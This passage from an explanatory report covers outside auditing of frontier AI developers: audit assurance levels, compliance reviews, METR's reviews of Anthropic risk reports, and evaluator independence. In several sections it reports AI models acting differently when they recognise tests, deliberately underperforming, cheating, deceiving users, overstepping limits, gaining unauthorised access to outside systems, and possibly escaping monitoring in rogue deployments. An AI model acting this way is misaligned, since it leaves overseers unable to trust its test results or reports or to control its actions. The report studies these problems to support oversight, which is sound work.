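| AAL-2 (moderate) | One or more systems, plus wider company practices | Some access to the models' internals, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing, interviews across departments | Months | It is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the sampled areas are typical |
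| AAL-3 (high) | All the company's activities | Full access to every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several years | It may hide things, but it has not compromised the auditors' monitoring tools |
| AAL-4 (very high) | All activities, including hardware and physical sites | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Continuous | None; it may be trying hard to cheat |

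An AAL-1 audit would verify little of the monitoring promise, because it focuses on one system and the promise covers the whole company. The auditor could read the policy and ask the head of monitoring about it. At AAL-2, the auditor could test a sample of runs, which would probably expose carelessness but not a determined effort to hide something. Compute accounting becomes thorough at AAL-3, so the auditor could tell whether the list of runs is complete. Readers who think the company might forge its logs would need AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to verifying arms control treaties and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

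The scale also guards against what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. For example, an auditor might confirm that the company monitors its main coding agent perfectly but never learn about an experimental agent with wider permissions. A finding might also stop being true a month later, after an engineer changes a setting.

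Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small next to the cost of training a frontier model, so money is probably less of a constraint than the shortage of qualified auditors and of companies willing to let them in. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they know the practicalities but also stand to gain from demand for audits.

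### Designing a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues group the choices facing a company that wants an outsider to check whether it follows its own framework into three packages. In the minimalist version, one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) looks at structural evidence such as organisation charts and board minutes, and grades the framework's commitments as written. The company then announces that a review took place, but does not commit to delaying anything if the result is bad.

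The middle version adds a specialist in testing AI models, evidence about procedures, interviews with staff and a short list of controls. The company repeats the review every year, publishes the overall result, and delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. The comprehensive version uses more specialists, all four tiers of evidence and a detailed list of controls, and ends with a public summary.

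Homewood and colleagues think the first two versions are feasible for a leading developer's first review. For the monitoring promise, though, the minimalist version would show little more than that a monitoring policy exists and someone is in charge of it. The company could then announce an outside compliance review that had almost no chance of finding non-compliance. The middle version would be much more informative, but it would need to include log samples before anyone could rely on the word "all".

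The timing of reviews also matters. If staff know that reviewers come every October, they may follow the rules most carefully in October, which Homewood and colleagues call "review-time behavior". Reviews that follow a major incident or precede a release partly avoid this problem, but there may be long gaps between them. For a promise about monitoring, a simple partial remedy is to sample logs from months before the company knew a review was coming.

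Reviewers can also reach the wrong answer. They may be too lenient because they want to keep a large client, or may fail a company unfairly because they misread a vague commitment. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers finish by listing the commitments that were too vague to assess. That list may be among the most useful products of a first review, since the company can learn from it what to rewrite and outsiders can learn which promises to ignore for now.

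### Auditors inside the company

Outside reviewers come occasionally, and developers have good reason to limit what they see. An internal audit function, whose staff check the company's risk management and report to its board, could do part of this work year-round. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes it as the third of three lines of defence. In the monitoring example, the engineers who run the agents would be the first line and the safety staff who set the monitoring rules would be the second. Internal auditors would test whether both groups had done their jobs.

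Listed companies and banks already use internal auditors. The EU's Code of Practice gives AI developers a reason to do the same, because signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate. Professional standards entitle internal auditors to all the information they need, and an in-house team can examine sensitive logs without taking them outside the company's secure systems.

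Internal auditors can also work closer to the pace of AI development. Gomez and colleagues note that companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, so the findings at an AI developer may be months out of date. They suggest rapid six-to-eight-week reviews after incidents, and automated checks of areas such as logging. An automated check could compare the company's computing records with its monitoring logs every night. It would cover every recorded run, so it could test a claim about "all" runs in a way that a sample of 150 cannot.

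Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can gain undue influence over it, and that it depends on auditors being able to recognise bad practice. Outsiders may also feel that the company is checking its own work. Microsoft submits its safety framework to internal audit, but Stelling and colleagues found it unclear whether the auditors test how well the company's risk controls work or only whether staff follow the procedure. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is for a chief audit executive inside the company to bring in outside specialists for particular jobs. An external auditor could then re-run some of the internal team's checks and, if the results hold up, rely on the rest.

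### The industry's narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the leading developers approached outside review in August 2025. They used it "where appropriate", mostly to test claims about a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. Outside assessors can confirm the company's own tests by repeating them or examining their design, apply different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. The Forum considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, when a safeguard is new, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. It also says that outside assessments cannot replace a company's internal safety work, and that assessors should receive no more information than they need.

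There are practical reasons for this restraint. Few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely, every disclosure risks a leak, and repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. It makes sense to focus scarce expertise on the most dangerous models.

However, the developer decides when a model is close enough to a threshold to need an outsider. The Forum's approach also assesses individual models, so an outsider might test the monitoring software as one of a model's safeguards but would have no particular reason to ask whether it covered every agent in the company. The Forum's report explicitly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance, so this gap doesn't mean that the Forum objects to wider audits. Its members went further in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two other companies pledged to work with "an independent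 external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

### When a company stages the evidence

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back in normal driving, when some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road.

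An AI company could stage compliance in a similar way. It might switch on full monitoring only for the weeks of the audit, or give the auditor a more cautious model than the one its customers and staff use. Auditors can counter this much as the emissions researchers did, by measuring ordinary operations. At AAL-2, they would check that the statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models match. Brundage and colleagues also recommend secure test environments where the company cannot watch or influence the tests, so that it cannot prepare its models for them. At AAL-4, auditors would add unannounced inspections and pay bounties to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing. These measures are expensive, but they rest on a reasonable expectation that a large deception leaves traces in computing records and in participants' memories.

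### When a model recognises the test

An AI model can produce the same discrepancy without anyone at the company intending it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect the test, but a language model may work out that it is being tested from clues such as an implausible file name or a suspiciously convenient temptation. The developer may then be honest and as misled as the auditor, so inspections and whistleblowers won't help.

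Models now often recognise when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a model's internal activity that suggested it recognised an evaluation in about 26% of problems on a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations with users of Anthropic's Claude. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, which readers need to know to interpret the results.

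One worry is that models behave better when they think they are being watched, and there is some evidence for this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days and covered a single task, tentative. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found a similar pattern in three open-weight models. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. However, test awareness did not seem to influence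 outcomes systematically across the benchmark.

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite when they compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports. The models often guessed that they were in a test but did not always guess what it measured. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they treated the warning as a trick. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

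An auditor therefore cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that a model behaves somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Test results can make a model look better or worse than it is, and the error varies with the model and with the purpose it infers for the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That decision was sensible, and more auditors may have to do the same.

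Auditors have some partial remedies. They can study logs of real use, where models suspect a test much less often, although rare behaviour may never appear in them. They can make tests more realistic, although OpenAI has found that an environment convincing to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. With access to a model's internals, they can try to suppress its recognition of the test. One experiment cited in *A Calibrated Instrument* succeeded in this, but with a model that researchers had trained to behave differently under test. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit procedure that produces a restricted claim instead of a score. For example, an auditor might state that a model behaved safely in a set of tests, half of which it appeared to recognise.

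Most of the monitoring promise avoids this problem because it concerns what the company does with its logs. But the problem does arise when an auditor tests the monitoring software by asking an agent to attempt sabotage. An agent that recognizes the test might not try hard, which would make the software seem more effective than it is.

### Claims that nobody can verify yet

With enough access, auditors can already check many promises about disclosure and procedure. They can confirm that a test took place, that a committee met before a release, or that the company monitored nearly all the runs in its computing records. Current methods cannot verify promises about what a model will do or how much risk remains.

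One such claim is that a model will behave as its developer intends wherever people use it. OpenAI wants to know this "across far more situations than we can ever test", according to a statement quoted in РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure test results mean much outside the test's specific settings.

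Auditors also cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They can report that they failed to bring it out in three weeks of trying, which is worth knowing, but someone with more time or better methods might succeed. The model might also underperform deliberately. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that models could do this on instructions from people or by their own choice, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

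Verifying a company's assurance that it has no secret training runs would require the compute accounting of AAL-3 or the hardware checks of AAL-4. A promise to keep the probability of catastrophe below some threshold, like the one made at Seoul, is even harder to verify. An auditor can find mistakes in the reasoning behind the company's estimate but cannot confirm the number.

A slightly stronger version of the monitoring promise would also be beyond what an auditor can currently test. An auditor could test "We monitor all internal AI agent activity" to within a percent or two, but not "Our monitoring would catch any agent that tried to sabotage our work." The second claim depends on how well a capable model could hide sabotage, and no current test reliably elicits a model's full ability.

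## What have outside reviewers found inside AI companies?

Between October 2025 and November 2026 the nonprofit METR published five reviews of Anthropic's written arguments about the risk from its own models. Each time it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. But its objections to the evidence became more serious, and by October 2026 it agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

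| Review | Anthropic's claim | Non-public evidence METR used | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, written answers, staff interviews | Agreed |
| March 2026 | The same, for Claude Opus 4.6 | Five passages missing from the public version, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
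| May 2026 | Risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research is very low | Additional internal materials, some of them from an earlier review | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Risk from misalignment in the models of July 2026 is low | The internal version of the risk report | Best guess was to agree, with little confidence in the evidence |
| November 2026 | Risk from those models automating research is low | Private version of the report, internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, staff interviews | Agreed, but thought a warning threshold might already have been crossed |

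### The first review

Anthropic wrote the 2025 report as practice for duties that its policy might later impose (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). The report concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic described nine ways a misaligned model could prepare the ground for a later catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. It gave three general reasons not to worry much about any of them: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

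In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR split Anthropic's case into 16 claims and judged each separately. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, which concerned hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning as they work, and Anthropic's confidence in its monitoring depended partly on that text revealing any bad intentions. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of simple, "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down, but considered this unlikely because of the model's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models.

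METR also found that some of Anthropic's arguments were weaker than they seemed. Anthropic had said that Opus 4 was easy to trick into ignoring its instructions, and took this as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that this was barely evidence, since a model that is easy to trick may still be capable. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because staff would then trust it with less. METR pointed out that such a model might be waiting for a better opportunity.

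### The right conclusion on weak evidence

By March 2026 METR was less sure that Anthropic's tests would detect a problem. In its review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the model might have recognised when it was being tested for misaligned behaviour, which would make the results less informative. The reviewers also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. They agreed that the risk was very low, but said their confidence was based partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

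The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued, partly based on a staff survey, that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any field. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. A more basic problem was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger that would arise if AI greatly sped up AI research before it could fully automate the work.

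In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in important fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. Anthropic then prepared a revised version, but METR did not change its verdict on the evidence.

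A reviewer can therefore agree with a conclusion without endorsing the case for it. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR came from weeks of uneventful public use after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and a company cannot have that evidence when it decides whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its method could give the same reassuring answer about a more dangerous model. A regulator who read only that METR agreed would miss this risk.

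### Why METR agreed in October 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on its models up to July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system it calls Model 2. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because Anthropic often argues that it would have seen a given kind of misbehaviour if it were happening. It would also see nothing if a model could hide its misbehaviour. Anthropic also claims that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects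 everything a model does. If it has missed it, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on October 20. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

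This makes the verdict much less reassuring than it sounds. Good alignment training or strong safeguards might keep protecting people as models improve, but a limit on capability disappears as the company builds better models. METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and provides little evidence about their successors. Anthropic had already released one successor, Claude Opus 5.5, by the time the review appeared.

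The reviewers were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. A favourable review is strong evidence of low risk only if the review would probably have been unfavourable had the risk been high. Suppose a reader is at first 80% sure that the risk is low, and that METR would agree with Anthropic 90% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. METR's agreement should raise the reader's confidence only to about 86%. If METR would agree just 10% of the time when the risk was high, its agreement should raise that confidence to about 97%. These numbers are invented, but METR's doubts suggest that its agreement was closer to the weaker evidence in the first example.

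Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review but did neither, and the conclusions did not change when it checked the text.

Some of the doubt would remain even after a longer review. Redwood Research argues that current methods do not strongly support the claim that an alignment assessment would reveal a model's hidden tendencies. Those methods include capability tests and auditing games, in which testers look for a problem that researchers have planted in a model. The criticism applies to METR as well as Anthropic, because METR has relied on such claims in its own risk assessments.

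### A warning threshold that may have passed

METR had far more access for the November review. It was separately assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it used the same access to check the August report's section on automated research, which had rated that risk "low". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

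Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI assistance, and the company judged in August that it had not reached it. METR conducted a separate assessment using internal data it received from the company between mid-August and late October. It found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

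That range includes values both below and above a doubling, which may be why METR said only that a crossing was plausible. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a stronger statement from METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. The two statements may not conflict, because the review concerned the models of July while the assessment continued into October.

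Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but readers must still take a central part of METR's judgement on trust.

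A model's ability to automate AI research is one of the conditions that can make outside comment on a risk report compulsory, so the company's own judgement about whether a model has reached that threshold can affect whether anyone outside must examine its reasoning. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request outside comment, but it had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

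### Four companies at once

METR's reviews of Anthropic began with a case the company had written. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR instead chose the question itself. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026 could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed companies rather than individual models, so it could include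 unreleased systems.

The report analyzes the problem in terms of means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation. On means, METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. The evidence included benchmarks, information from the companies, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

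To assess motive, METR examined incidents of misbehaviour. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the report, puts the number at 44. The incidents came from the companies' published documents, private disclosures to METR, and METR's own tests. METR rated them by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and by what it did to avoid detection. Faced with hard tasks, agents routinely deceived users or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. At least 16% of the apparent successes on the hardest tasks involved cheating. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

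The 44 incidents show what agents sometimes do, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the companies chose which private incidents to report and a company that looks harder for misbehaviour will have more to disclose. The 16% figure is more useful as a rate because METR could count all the apparently successful runs in its own tests, though it doesn't directly measure how agents behave in ordinary work.

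METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months as capabilities improved. The conclusion covers only rogue deployments, not less direct ways in which AI could undermine human control.

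Opportunity depended largely on monitoring. METR's *Updates* records that outside testers found gaps in the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's August risk report describes its monitoring during training, evaluations and everyday internal use, and lists the limitations of that monitoring. Anthropic also announced wider changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in response to incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

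### The option to leave quietly

Any of the four companies could have withdrawn from the Frontier Risk Report without METR telling the public. Each company kept this option until it approved the use of its non-public information, and by then it had seen METR's private report. METR acknowledged this and said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

Under this arrangement, readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined, disliked what METR found and left. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published findings will make the industry look better than it is. There is no evidence that any company left, and some of the four might never have taken part without the option to leave undisclosed.

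METR also made smaller concessions. It noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were left out without a note. It sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. A regulator can therefore use the report to judge the general state of internal AI use in early 2026, but not to decide which company needs attention first.

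### What the companies would not have reported alone

Some of the benefit of outside review came before publication. A draft of METR's 2025 review listed six significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report. Anthropic's revisions dealt with many of these, and the published review listed three significant and nine minor issues. The revisions made the report clearer and improved its argument but didn't change its conclusion, so they are modest evidence of the review's influence.

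METR also compared the complete 2025 report with the public version. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction, and it judged the redactions reasonable. Only a few redactions mattered to METR's conclusions, mainly an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public description of what it had shared. Members of the public could not have made these checks themselves, because they could not tell from the redacted version whether the missing parts would change their minds.

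Preparing for a review can also uncover mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, but it might have taken much longer to do so without the review.

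### What the reviewers could not establish

In most of these reviews, METR depended on Anthropic for the facts. In 2025, for example, it gave the company an "assurance checklist" to confirm assumptions that METR's conclusion would depend on. METR asked follow-up questions about some answers and interviewed staff, but the process still relied largely on Anthropic's honesty, as the lowest assurance level does. METR said at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer that set out to game the review. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so, and a company trying to look good would be unlikely to have handed over the examples that lowered METR's opinion of its monitoring.

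The reviews also covered only parts of Anthropic's case. METR's list of publications includes reviews of the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research, but none of its section on chemical and biological weapons. Agreement with the first two sections is therefore not evidence about the third, in which Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block misuse that it had not noticed earlier.

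METR's list also doesn't include a comparable series of reviews for any other developer. Most of the detailed public criticism in this area therefore concerns Anthropic, which submitted its arguments for review and may look worse than rivals whose arguments no outsider has examined as closely. If people treated the number of published objections as a measure of danger, other companies would have a good reason to refuse a review.

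## Can reviewers be independent of the companies they review?

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments in 13 months, and some of them were harsh. But Anthropic had invited METR, decided what it could see, and could stop inviting it. Even an honest reviewer in that position can have reasons to be lenient with the company.

A reviewer's independence depends on at least five things: who selects the reviewer, who pays, who controls access to information, who can block or redact the findings, and who can end the arrangement. A reviewer may be independent in one respect and not in another. METR, for example, takes no payment for assessing risk, but it cannot do the work unless a developer gives it access.

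### The dispute over publication

Developers have usually had final approval over what reviewers publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company at the time required outside testers to submit their work for review and approval before publishing, to protect confidential information and check the facts. Its sample contracts treated anything a tester discovered by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. A tester who found a serious flaw before a launch therefore needed OpenAI's written permission to tell the public.

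METR and Redwood Research still worked under tight terms when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left OpenAI's premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

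In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring a team embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

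Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

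OpenAI's answer leaves most of the problem unsolved. A company that gives up the right to approve a report's text can still decide which facts in it are confidential. A fact about how a model was trained may be both a trade secret and the main evidence that the model is dangerous.

Reviewers may also soften a report without anyone ordering them to. METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also disclosed that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in writing and redacting the report. This disclosure is direct evidence that a company's power to withhold future invitations can influence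 a report.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access much like an employee's. The team members are embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows the material to outsiders who can report their reasoned conclusions. The update also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

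Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only organisation in it.

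Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. Employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

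These publication rights are strong, and much better than those METR had at OpenAI that summer. But Anthropic still chooses its reviewers and assigns each one to a tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish its findings.

Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. A trial period makes some sense, because a company cannot know in advance whether a new reviewer will keep its secrets. But this arrangement gives the reviewers with the weakest rights the most to gain from pleasing the company.

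### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On November 16 the company signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms at length:

| Reviewer | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
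| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run; the two sides have not agreed the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

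Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the four organisations good choices, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. A developer that decides what reviewers examine has a good deal of control over what they find, even if it never edits the report.

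Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what it can conclude.

The rules about talking to staff are stricter. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These limits protect OpenAI against rumours, but interviews are most useful for finding things that no document records, and those are the hardest to establish independently.

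OpenAI also approves the employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee worried about the company is unlikely to start a conversation on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that none of the four reviewers can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the reviewers, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

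The two programmes give similar answers to most of the five questions:

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | METR takes no fee; Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially | METR takes no fee; OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer payment to every assessor |
| Who controls access? | Anthropic; close to an employee's in the top tier | OpenAI, within a scope agreed for each project |
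| Who can block or redact findings? | Anthropic approves reports in the lowest tier and can redact the others; reviewers may criticise its redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo may explain their effect |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Anthropic, since the programme is voluntary | OpenAI; the pilots are short and renewal is voluntary |

The largest difference is in access. Neither company has given up control over who reviews it or for how long. Both promised independent evaluation when they signed the September accord at the White House, but President Trump has described the accord only as "morally binding", and it did not specify how companies should conduct the reviews.

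### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers depend on a company's employees as well as its executives. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

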